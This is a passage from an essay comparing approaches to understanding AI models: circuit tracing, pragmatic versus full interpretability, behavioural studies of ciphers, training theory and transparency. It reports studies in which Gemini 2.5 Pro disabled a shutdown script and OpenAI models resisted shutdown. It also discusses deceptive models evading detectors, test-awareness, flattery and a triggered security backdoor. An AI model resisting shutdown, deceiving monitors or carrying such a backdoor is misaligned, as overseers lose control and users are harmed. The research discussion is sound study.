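These findings describe the substitute, so the researchers tested them on the real model by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed but the estimate of the sum stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The 8 is what 9+9 would give. Suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 led to the answer 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, from 6+6. The researchers warn against reading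 much into the exact digits. Suppressing the approximate features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. Each path can fail without the other, which is good evidence that they are separate in the real model and not only in the graph.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interventions block knock-on effects up to a chosen layer, and features within that range are bound to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

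The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as before, and the team found nothing in it that matched the method the model described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that its own way of adding developed separately during training. The model gave this account after it had answered, so the example doesn't show how far to trust reasoning that a model writes before answering.

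When introducing the research, Anthropic argues that talking to a model can teach us only so much about how it works, because even people who study neuroscience don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

A patient behavioural researcher might have found evidence against the carrying story. Forgetting to carry in 36+59 gives 85, which is ten too low, and a bad estimate on the approximate path can produce the same error. But 31+52 requires no carrying, and a bad estimate could still give 73 or 93. Enough wrong answers of this kind would count against carrying. They wouldn't by themselves suggest the two paths, though, and a model that gets nearly all its two-digit sums right produces few of them to study.

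The tracing also showed that the feature for 6 and 9 was active on inputs that don't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result supports the argument for inspection because it connects behaviour on one kind of input to behaviour on a very different kind.

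Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach on a question with a more obvious shortcut. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or it could identify the state as Texas and then find the capital. The graph shows both processes. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar question about Oakland, the answer changed to Sacramento. That would be hard to explain if the model relied only on the memorised association.

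"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" argues that the greatest benefit of looking inside a model is finding hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test. When the researchers studied how the model writes rhyming couplets, they expected it to improvise each line and find a rhyme at the end. Instead, features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were already active before the line began, and suppressing them made the model write a line that ended in "habit". Once researchers have a hypothesis, simpler tools may be enough to check it. However, the only evidence that the result surprised the team is its own recollection, because it didn't write down its expectations beforehand.

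These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They found evidence of planning in about half of the poems they examined, but can't say whether the model improvised the others or the method failed to detect a plan.

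A low success rate is less of a problem when tracing is used to show that a mechanism exists than when it is used to show that none does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that tracing would find it one time in four if it were there. If a search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with their present methods would be only very modest evidence of safety.

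### Full explanation as the goal

People convinced by the case for inspection still disagree about how much of a network researchers need to explain. Gao wants to understand neural networks fully. He concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but argues that researchers can measure progress towards it with increasingly strict tests.

Researchers can test an explanation of when a feature is active by predicting the feature's activations from the explanation alone, putting the predictions into the model in place of the real values, and checking whether it still performs as well. Causal scrubbing tests explanations of circuits by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For instance, if the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku really depends only on last digits, then replacing its activations with those from 16+29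 while the model is adding 36+59 should still produce the answer 95.

Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others can think of, so researchers use easier tests and try to work up to stricter ones. Gao considers this healthy because a field can tell whether it is improving when its tests leave a lot of room for improvement. However, this approach weakens the incentive to use stricter tests, because a result that passes one may look no more impressive than an older result that passed an easier test. Gao proposes that researchers value rigour more when they judge one another's papers.

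As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's recent circuits with one from 2022 for a simple language task. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the neuron blocks entirely. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) did this by forcing most of the models' weights to zero. He hopes the approach will eventually produce a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that studying it will teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2. He allows that full understanding may turn out to be impossible, but thinks the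 possible benefit justifies the attempt.

### Partial knowledge and practical tasks

Nanda once shared the hope of taking a network apart completely. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he restates the argument that a clever, deceptive model can fake its behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internals, and explains why he no longer thinks inspection can provide highly reliable safeguards. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep problems, but says the argument depends on an unstated assumption that inspection has none as deep. Superposition and the errors of current tools would prevent confident conclusions even if no model tried to hide anything. Nanda still wants inspection as one safeguard among several, because it may catch failures that the others miss.

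By the end of 2025 Nanda's whole team had changed direction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by progress, including its own, towards complete reverse engineering. Its methods struggled with the behaviours that matter most in current models, such as long written reasoning and the use of software tools. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for one that researchers have disabled, made experiments hard to interpret.

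These complaints rest on the team's suspicion that a network has some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect how well it performs. The team's successes came from the readable part, and it is content to leave much of the rest unexplained. Gao's programme has to explain the tail too, because it aims for full understanding. The tail's importance for safety depends on whether it could contain a dangerous mechanism. Wiblin raises this worry in his interview with Nanda, noting that deception could be in the last 10% or 1% that nobody understands.

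In the new approach, the team starts from a long-term safety goal and looks for a practical task on current models, called a proxy task, that would show progress towards it. If the goal is to uncover hidden aims in future systems, one group of researchers might train a model to have a secret aim and another might try to discover it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to more complicated ones only if those fail. The team welcomes open-ended exploration, but tries to check after about two weeks whether it has led to a prediction that an experiment can confirm.

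In the team's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to let the shutdown happen. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it clearly that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time. They ended their investigation there, without examining the model's activations. The explanation may not hold for other models, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

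In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gives an example from Anthropic in which internals mattered. Researchers reduced a model's awareness that it was being tested by subtracting one simple pattern from its activations, without needing a detailed account of how the model recognised tests. Nanda's team concludes that partial understanding can be enough, and that ambitious work should also prove useful on practical tasks.

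### The argument between the two programmes

A commenter on Gao's essay objects that no human could fully understand a model, because models absorb much of the world's detail and nobody could hold it all in mind. Gao's side might respond that a person need only be able to answer any particular question about a model, given enough time. The commenter replies that to be certain of an answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make the answer wrong, which again requires all the detail. If answers need only be very likely to be right, the commenter no longer sees how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one.

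The objection is a strong argument against certainty, but a weaker one against the tests Gao proposes, which can be met to different degrees and don't require anyone to memorise a model. An aircraft engineer doesn't hold every part in mind either, and works from a description that other people have checked piece by piece. However, an aircraft is designed to keep most of its parts from interfering with one another, and a trained network may lack such a design.

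Gao's main reply to the pragmatic side is that he expects very advanced AI to look quite different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply. A fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning, as can happen when someone solves a computer problem by flipping vaguely relevant settings. People who know why a fix works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. The commenter who thinks full understanding is impossible accepts part of this argument, agreeing that many of the ambitious lines of research are more likely to carry over to very different systems.

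Google DeepMind answers that it is hard to tell in advance which knowledge will carry over, and that much of what interpretability researchers learn already fails to transfer. The team expects that if powerful AI arrives within a few years, the first dangerous systems will resemble current language models, which would make knowledge of current models the most useful kind. Here the two sides disagree largely about forecasts, which neither can settle by studying today's networks.

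Another commenter on Gao's essay worries that if researchers keep changing a model until a detector finds no deceptive thoughts, they may end up with either an honest model or one whose deception the detector misses. Researchers who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly, and the commenter thinks a deeper method may also be harder to fool. The Google DeepMind team recognises a version of this danger in its own tasks. A lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as a written plan to lie, could score perfectly on a test and still fail against a careful liar.

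Some of the team's readers object to the emphasis on visible results. One argues that nobody can predict the most important discoveries from their uses, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their work by its effects within ten years. The team says this might be true and wants some researchers to work that way, but it thinks too many already do because most of them enjoy curiosity-driven research. Some cases support the critics. Potts points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) later helped researchers design better versions of a different type of language model.

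*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) criticises the effect of practical tasks on the field as a whole. It distinguishes learning how a model works from improving a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. Research can do either without the other. Work on internals is slow and expensive, and under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with methods that skip the internals altogether. Yogesh fears that only projects that improve the measure will survive, and that people will stop asking what they learned about the model.

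Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, which use a language model to translate another model's activations into readable text. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the translator may describe things that aren't there. Yogesh concludes that the method provides no traceable mechanism and may mislead people who use it to monitor a model.

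The example supports the complaint about understanding better than the complaint about tasks. A translator that invents thoughts should fail a well-designed task in which the researchers know what the model is hiding. The Google DeepMind team also accepts tasks that measure understanding directly, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. But Yogesh's worry about incentives remains, because researchers can make such predictions correctly without knowing anything about the internals. The team's experience with sparse autoencoders partly fits this worry. The team found them useful for discovering unexpected things in a model, but gave them lower priority after simpler methods outperformed them on several tasks.

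The two camps claim some of the same work. Gao counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as ambitious research that gives up some rigour to handle large models. Google DeepMind counts the discovery of planning inside models among the successes of partial understanding. It also praises a five-person Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey, the first author of the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, for its pragmatic work on testing new models. Lindsey finds practical tasks useful as a final check but not much help while exploring.

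Their priorities still differ in later work. Posts that link to Gao's essay include one from January 2026 on models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted, and a June report on a workshop about using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. Engels, a lead author on a 2026 paper with the Google DeepMind team, describes wanting a qualitative sense of how a model behaves in everyday use, training and tests, so that researchers can discover new behaviours and find their causes.

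## The case for studying behaviour, training and large-scale patterns

Engels wants to learn about models from their behaviour and training as well as from their internals. Some researchers go further and doubt that taking a network apart is the best way to understand it. One group studies patterns across many neurons instead of single parts. Another group studies how networks are trained, and behavioural scientists study what the finished systems do. These approaches are compatible, but their supporters rely on different arguments, some of which conflict.

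### Patterns across many neurons

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI models are complex systems, made of huge numbers of components joined by many weak connections. Scientists usually study such systems at the level where regularities appear. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up the contributions of every neuron.

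A pattern can be obvious across a group of neurons and almost invisible in any one of them. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's activation is on average a tenth of a standard deviation higher when the model reads a false sentence than when it reads a true one. A researcher who uses one neuron to guess whether a sentence is false will be right about 52% of the time. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is a hundredth of a single neuron's. The averages for true and false sentences are then ten standard deviations apart, and a guess based on the average is wrong about three times in ten million.

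Real neurons don't vary independently, so the gain is smaller in practice. But removing any one of these neurons would hardly change the average, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that none mattered.

Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore reject part-by-part analysis, but they support studying a model's internals through representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit of study. Researchers look for the pattern that goes with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it, for example by steering. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, which he and Hiscott credit with making models more honest, harder to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. They also argue that Amodei's comparison with an MRI scan supports their view, because a brain scan can show which areas are active during a task but can't trace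 a thought from neuron to neuron.

Advocates of this approach argue that single parts reveal little, and their main evidence is that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. This is good evidence against judging a part only by the effect of removing it, but weaker evidence against studying parts. Doctors learn a lot from studying kidneys even though people can live with one.

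Lillicrap and Kording's point about gases weakens the comparison with the weather, because the parts of a trained network aren't interchangeable the way molecules are. A network may still have useful large-scale variables, but its size and complexity don't guarantee them, so researchers have to find and test each one.

### Can a model fit into a paragraph?

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, or a billionth of a terabyte. They suspect that if such a short explanation could capture what the model does, a much smaller model would have been enough. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

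Lillicrap and Kording report that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the smaller versions. Their figures for Go are even less encouraging. If a game has 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games. If each experiment ruled out half of the remaining games, singling out one would take about 5,315 experiments.

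But some findings rule out far more than half of the possibilities. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to fill in the table of answers for 20-bit strings, and the parity rule, if correct, eliminates all but one. Whether a behaviour has a short explanation therefore depends on whether it follows a rule, not on the number of possibilities. Parity follows a rule, while expert play in Go apparently doesn't.

An explanation also doesn't have to cover everything a model does. Nobody could compress a directory of a million random telephone numbers into a paragraph, but one sentence can explain that it lists people by surname. That is enough for someone who wants to know how to look up a number. Likewise, the researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers didn't need to describe what it knows about history.

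Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that compression loses edge cases, the rare situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Suppose a short explanation correctly predicts a medical model's advice for 999 patients out of 1,000. Among a million patients, the explanation would be wrong about 1,000, who may include most of the people the model harms. Looking for explanations may even make this problem worse. The essay cites the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people asked to explain something tend to search for general patterns and can overlook exceptions.

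How much the exceptions matter depends on the question, as with the parity box that gets one string wrong. The objection also applies to the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, because a single pattern for honesty is itself a drastic summary. Such a pattern may separate true from false sentences on average but fail on the unusual ones.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gives a more general reply in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study. Potts also rejects the claim that studying internals has brought no practical benefits. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image classifiers to build one that outperformed its competitors.

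Potts is right that researchers studying networks can run experiments that biologists can't. But being able to run any one experiment doesn't mean they can run them all. A network with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs of components and 167 billion groups of three, and any of these combinations might have an effect that its members don't have separately. Determinism doesn't help much, because it guarantees only that repeating an experiment will give the same result. Potts's argument gives a reason to keep looking for short explanations, but doesn't show that they exist.

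### Understanding the recipe

A program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording point out that researchers understand this code well and teach it to students, although nobody can explain the millions of weights that training produces. They conclude that, at least for now, people understand networks best through the recipe for making them, which consists of an architecture (how the parts connect), an objective (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), a learning rule (how each step changes the weights) and the data.

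On this view, the complexity of a trained network comes mostly from the world, through the data, so there is no reason to expect the network to be simple. The training recipe is also more useful for making changes. Someone who receives a trained image classifier but knows nothing about training can use it only for the task it already performs, while someone with the recipe can change the data or the objective to get a network for a different task. Lillicrap and Kording think neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

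The network that scores film reviews shows what a training recipe can explain. Its neuron B is active only if a review contains both "good" and "not". Suppose the other weights already have the right values and the training data contains no review with both words. B's activation is then zero on every example, so the slope of the error with respect to B's output weight is also zero, and training never changes that weight. If it starts at 0.5, it stays there, and the network later gives "not good" a score of 0.5 instead of −1. A person who knows the recipe can predict, without looking at the trained weights, that the network will score reviews like those in its training data correctly and that its score for "not good" will depend on the chance starting value of B's output weight.

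But researchers can't predict the score from the recipe alone. If the weight starts at −0.3 in a second training run, the network will give "not good" a score of −0.3. Both runs use the same architecture, objective, learning rule and data, and differ only in a randomly chosen starting value. To find out which of the two networks they have, researchers must test it on "not good" or look at the weight. They could also record the starting value and repeat the training exactly, but this would only give them another copy of the weights.

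Davies and Khakzar (2024) make this objection in general terms in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Earlier researchers had described a network that learns by trial and error at each of Marr's three levels. The goal was to choose the actions that earn the most reward, the algorithm was the learning algorithm, and the implementation was the software. Davies and Khakzar accept that this description is useful for designing such systems, but call it "orthogonal" to what the trained network represents and how it makes its choices.

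### A scientific theory of learning

A person can understand every line of a training program without understanding what happens when it runs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, because researchers can measure every weight at every step. The theory would deal mainly with averages and totals, as the physics of gases does, and would have to make predictions that experiments can refute.

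One of their examples concerns the size of training steps. Suppose the error depends on a single weight w and equals ½sw², where the sharpness s measures how strongly the error curve bends. The slope is sw. Each training step subtracts η times the slope from w, where η is the learning rate, so w becomes (1 − ηs)w. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, the new value is −0.5w, and repeated steps bring the weight closer to zero, where the error is smallest. With s = 25, the new value is −1.5w, so each step overshoots zero by more than the last. The boundary between the two cases is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

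When researchers train typical neural networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness in the most strongly curved direction rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. Later work explained that the weights don't diverge because overshooting pushes them towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Researchers found this precise, tested regularity in the training of very different networks without interpreting individual neurons.

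Scaling laws are better known. Within a family of similar models, the error on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation used for training. If the exponent for computation were 0.1, ten times as much computation would cut the error by about 21%, and a hundred times as much would cut it by about 37%. Companies use these laws to decide how to spend their computing budgets. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic models.

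An average error also reveals little about particular behaviours. A coding agent that inserts a security hole in one request in a million could have almost the same average error as one that never does. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary. They hope a theory of training can do for interpretability what evolution does for biology, by explaining why networks develop the mechanisms that researchers find in them.

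A theory of training would explain more about individual models if different networks tended to learn the same things. There is some evidence that they do. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language models and vision models become more alike as the models improve. Simon and colleagues caution that the measured agreement depends heavily on the method used. Even strong agreement on typical inputs wouldn't show how a network handles cases its training data doesn't cover, such as "not good" in the review network.

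They also answer the complaint that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without success. Large, capable networks are recent, experiments on them are quick, and other sciences also took decades to develop. Parts of the theory already have practical uses, such as helping engineers choose settings on a small model that still work on a much larger one. They concede that a full account of a large language model will take considerable time.

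### Learning about processes from behaviour

Neuroscientists have made a similar argument about brains. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) ask whether examining a processor is the best way to discover the processes it carries out. Many neuroscientists try to explain behaviour by manipulating a group of neurons to test whether it is necessary or sufficient for that behaviour. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* argues that using theory and careful experiments to break down the behaviour itself is equally important for understanding it.

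The parity box shows how behaviour can reveal a process without anyone opening the box. Suppose someone times the lamp and finds that each additional one in the string delays the answer by the same amount. That suggests the box deals with the ones in turn, perhaps by flipping a running bit, because a box that looks up stored answers should take equally long for every string. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a stored table could have a built-in delay, but it makes it considerably more likely that the box deals with the ones in turn.

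The cause of a behaviour is sometimes outside the brain. Treviño, Arias-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroscience of Behavior*, describe how young infants make stepping movements and later stop. The infants stop because their legs become too heavy, not because the developing brain suppresses the movements, and the stepping returns when water supports their weight. Treviño and colleagues conclude that behaviour and neural activity have to be studied together, since neither can be fully understood without the other.

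Davies and Khakzar see a warning for behavioural research in the history of psychology. In the 1950s, behaviourists tried to explain what people do entirely through stimulus and response. They couldn't account for working memory, problem solving or how children learn language, and psychologists turned to the mental processes in between. Davies and Khakzar think much of AI research still makes the behaviourists' assumption. But the psychologists who replaced behaviourism mostly inferred hidden processes from reaction times, errors and the number of items people could remember, rather than by examining brains. The history is therefore a much stronger argument against explanations that leave out internal processes than against using behaviour to discover them.

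A behavioural experiment on mice showed that memories formed within a few hours of each other become linked. Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022), in *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism*, describe mice that explored one chamber and then, five hours later, another. Two days afterwards, researchers gave them a mild shock in the second chamber. The mice later froze in fear in both chambers, though they had never been shocked in the first. Mice that had visited the chambers a week apart froze only in the second.

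The behavioural finding didn't reveal why the opportunity to link memories ends. The effect could fade, or something in the brain could end it. The researchers suspected a receptor called CCR5, which becomes more active in the relevant neurons in the hours after learning. Activating it with light before the second visit stopped the memories from linking, while removing or suppressing it let mice link memories from visits a week apart. Bickle and colleagues think experiments like this, which change a molecule and watch the whole animal, make it unnecessary to argue about which level is the right one. The experiment also depended on the earlier behavioural finding, because without it nobody would have known what the receptor was supposed to explain.

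### Machines as animals in the wild

In *Machine Behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues propose a science that would study AI systems the way biologists and social scientists study animals and people. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Iyad Rahwan got the idea from his friendship with the animal behaviourist Iain Couzin, and wondered why only computer scientists were studying algorithms. He then recruited 22 colleagues from fields including robotics, economics and anthropology.

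The proposal draws on four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops during an individual's life, what function it serves, and how it evolved. The same questions apply to a chatbot that flatters its users. What computation inside the model produces the flattery? Which training examples or rewards led to it? What does it achieve, such as higher ratings from users? Which features did the developers carry over from earlier models? Only the first question is mainly about internals, so answering it completely would leave the other three open.

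Some behaviour appears only when systems interact. Suppose one shop's program always sets the price of a book at 1.2 times a rival's price, and the rival's program always sets its price at 0.99 times the first shop's. Each rule looks harmless, but together they multiply the price by 1.188 each round, so a £10 book costs over £300 after twenty rounds. Someone who read both programs and knew they would respond to each other could predict this, but someone who read only one could not.

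The Nautilus essay *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline* warns against treating machines too much like people or animals, because their behaviour may differ from anything biologists have seen. If it does, a test designed for humans can miss a machine's peculiar weaknesses. Researchers need another way to decide what to test, and they could start from how the machine was trained.

### Which ciphers will a language model fail to decode?

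McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) combined the study of training with the study of behaviour in *Embers of Autoregression*. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, and the researchers reasoned that this should affect how models perform even on tasks that seem unrelated to next-word prediction. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.

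One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "how" becomes "ipx". A person who can undo one of the 25 possible shifts can undo them all, but three shifts are much more common than the rest in a large collection of web text. A shift of 1 is an obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. If frequency affects performance, a model should do well on these three and badly on the others.

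The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 100 ordinary sentences in each cipher. They told it the size of the shift, showed it an example and asked for the decoded sentence. It decoded 82% correctly for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but only 2% for a shift of 2. For a shift of 13 it got about half right, and for each of the other 22 shifts less than 3%. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, since a shift of 2 lies between two shifts that the model handled well. Other tasks gave similar results:

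| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Applying a formula | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order (about as common) | 80% |

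The last row helps check whether reverse order is simply harder for a model. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

The second prediction, about likely answers, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message. The second is how likely the answer is as text, whatever the message. One of the test sentences asked whether people were building a bridge "of their owl". Suppose the model's imperfect decoding makes the coded word 20 times as probable if the original was "owl" as if it was "own", and that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence. The model should then favour "own" by 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1. If its decoding were perfect, "own" would have probability zero, however likely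 it was as text.

GPT-4 did write "own". With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of likely sentences but only 13% of sentences whose words had been scrambled into an improbable order. With a shift of 10, a cipher it could barely decode, the second factor dominated, and it sometimes answered with famous lines such as "To be or not to be".

GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers examined. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents, but they couldn't check this. Their account describes the problem the model has to solve, at Marr's computational level, and they don't claim that the model actually multiplies the two probabilities. The results don't show whether GPT-4 decoded a shift of 1 by counting back through the alphabet or by using memorised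 pairs of letters. Someone trying to repair the fault would need to know this, though it might not matter to someone deciding whether to trust the model with an unusual task.

### How later models did

GPT-4's scores don't show what current models can do. Some of the failures disappeared when models wrote out their steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that prompting models to decode one letter at a time greatly improved their results, though they still made many mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* anticipated this by claiming only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o correctly decoded a message with a shift of 6 after writing out every letter change, but got an encoding task wrong when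 it answered without writing out steps.

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was a harder test of the theory because OpenAI had also trained it to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but o1 still did better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones.

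On the original tests, the effect of task rarity almost vanished, with o1 doing about equally well on common and rare versions. Either the theory no longer applied or the tests had become too easy to show a difference. The researchers suspected that the tests might be too easy, so they made them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. As with the timing of the parity box, a measure of effort also showed a difference that the answers did not. o1 made acronyms from first and second letters almost perfectly (100% and 99.9% correct), but used far more reasoning tokens for second letters.

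McCoy and colleagues conclude that an account based on training has to consider every kind of training a model has had. That is sensible, but it makes the account easier to adjust after the fact. Researchers can attribute success on a rare task to training in reasoning, and failure to next-word prediction. The account remains testable as long as they specify in advance which of two tasks will be harder, as in the first study's comparisons. Such predictions are harder to make when companies don't publish how they trained their models, and OpenAI has not published the details for o1.

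Behavioural research also has a practical record. Potts, who defends the study of internals, concedes that progress in AI safety has so far come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. In 2025, people noticed from GPT-4o's answers that it had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI corrected this by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits to find or fix the problem.

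If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs searching for the model's weaknesses. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because Potts expects behavioural tests to begin to fail as the stakes rise and the settings become more adversarial. Models that can recognise a test would make this problem worse.

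## The case for interaction, contestation and the power to change a system

People who test a model for its developer can try thousands of inputs, and the developer can fix what they find. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's software can usually do neither, and seeing the model's weights wouldn't help her much. Some researchers start from her position and think people come to understand a system by interacting with it and seeing how it fits into the organisation around it. They care most about whether the people it affects can challenge its decisions.

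### Seeing and knowing

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) criticises an ideal of transparency based on the assumptions that observing a system gives insight, that insight gives knowledge, and that knowledge lets people govern the system and hold somebody responsible for it. The paper traces this ideal from the Enlightenment through freedom-of-information laws and nutrition labels to recent demands that companies open up their algorithms. It lists ten ways the ideal falls short.

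People with complete access to a system may still be unable to explain what they see. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, its engineers had access to the whole design and couldn't say exactly where the problem arose. Lillicrap and Kording were in the same position with their trained network, although researchers have much better tools now. Publishing a system's code, training data and test data would also capture it at only one moment, and the system may behave differently after the next update.

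An organisation can even use disclosure to hide information. If it has to release its records, it can print all of them, so that anyone looking for the incriminating page must search hundreds of reams.

Other limitations arise after people have seen inside a system. Transparency often works by shaming those responsible, but some of them can't be shamed. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, whose industry has so far resisted calls to open it up. Transparency also relies on individuals to find information, interpret it and act on it, which takes time and skills that many don't have. *Transparent to whom* draws the related conclusion that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience.

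Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system, at the people, institutions, data and code that together produce its effects. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 5.5%. Last year the bank lent to anyone below 6%, but a manager has since lowered the limit to 5%. The applicant is now refused a loan they would have got last year, and comparing the model's internals across the two years wouldn't show why, because its weights haven't changed. A refusal could also result from a data supplier recording a repaid debt as unpaid, or from a new policy that stops staff from overruling the model.

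How far this counts against inspection depends on which of their claims one accepts. They say that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, but that seeing the code isn't enough, which is easy to agree with. Their claim that the significance of such systems lies "not internally but relationally" is too strong. The coding agent that inserts a security hole when its input contains a certain phrase is a counterexample. If training produced that reaction by accident, the cause is in the weights, and no study of the company's staff or contracts would reveal it.

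### Learning a system by acting on it

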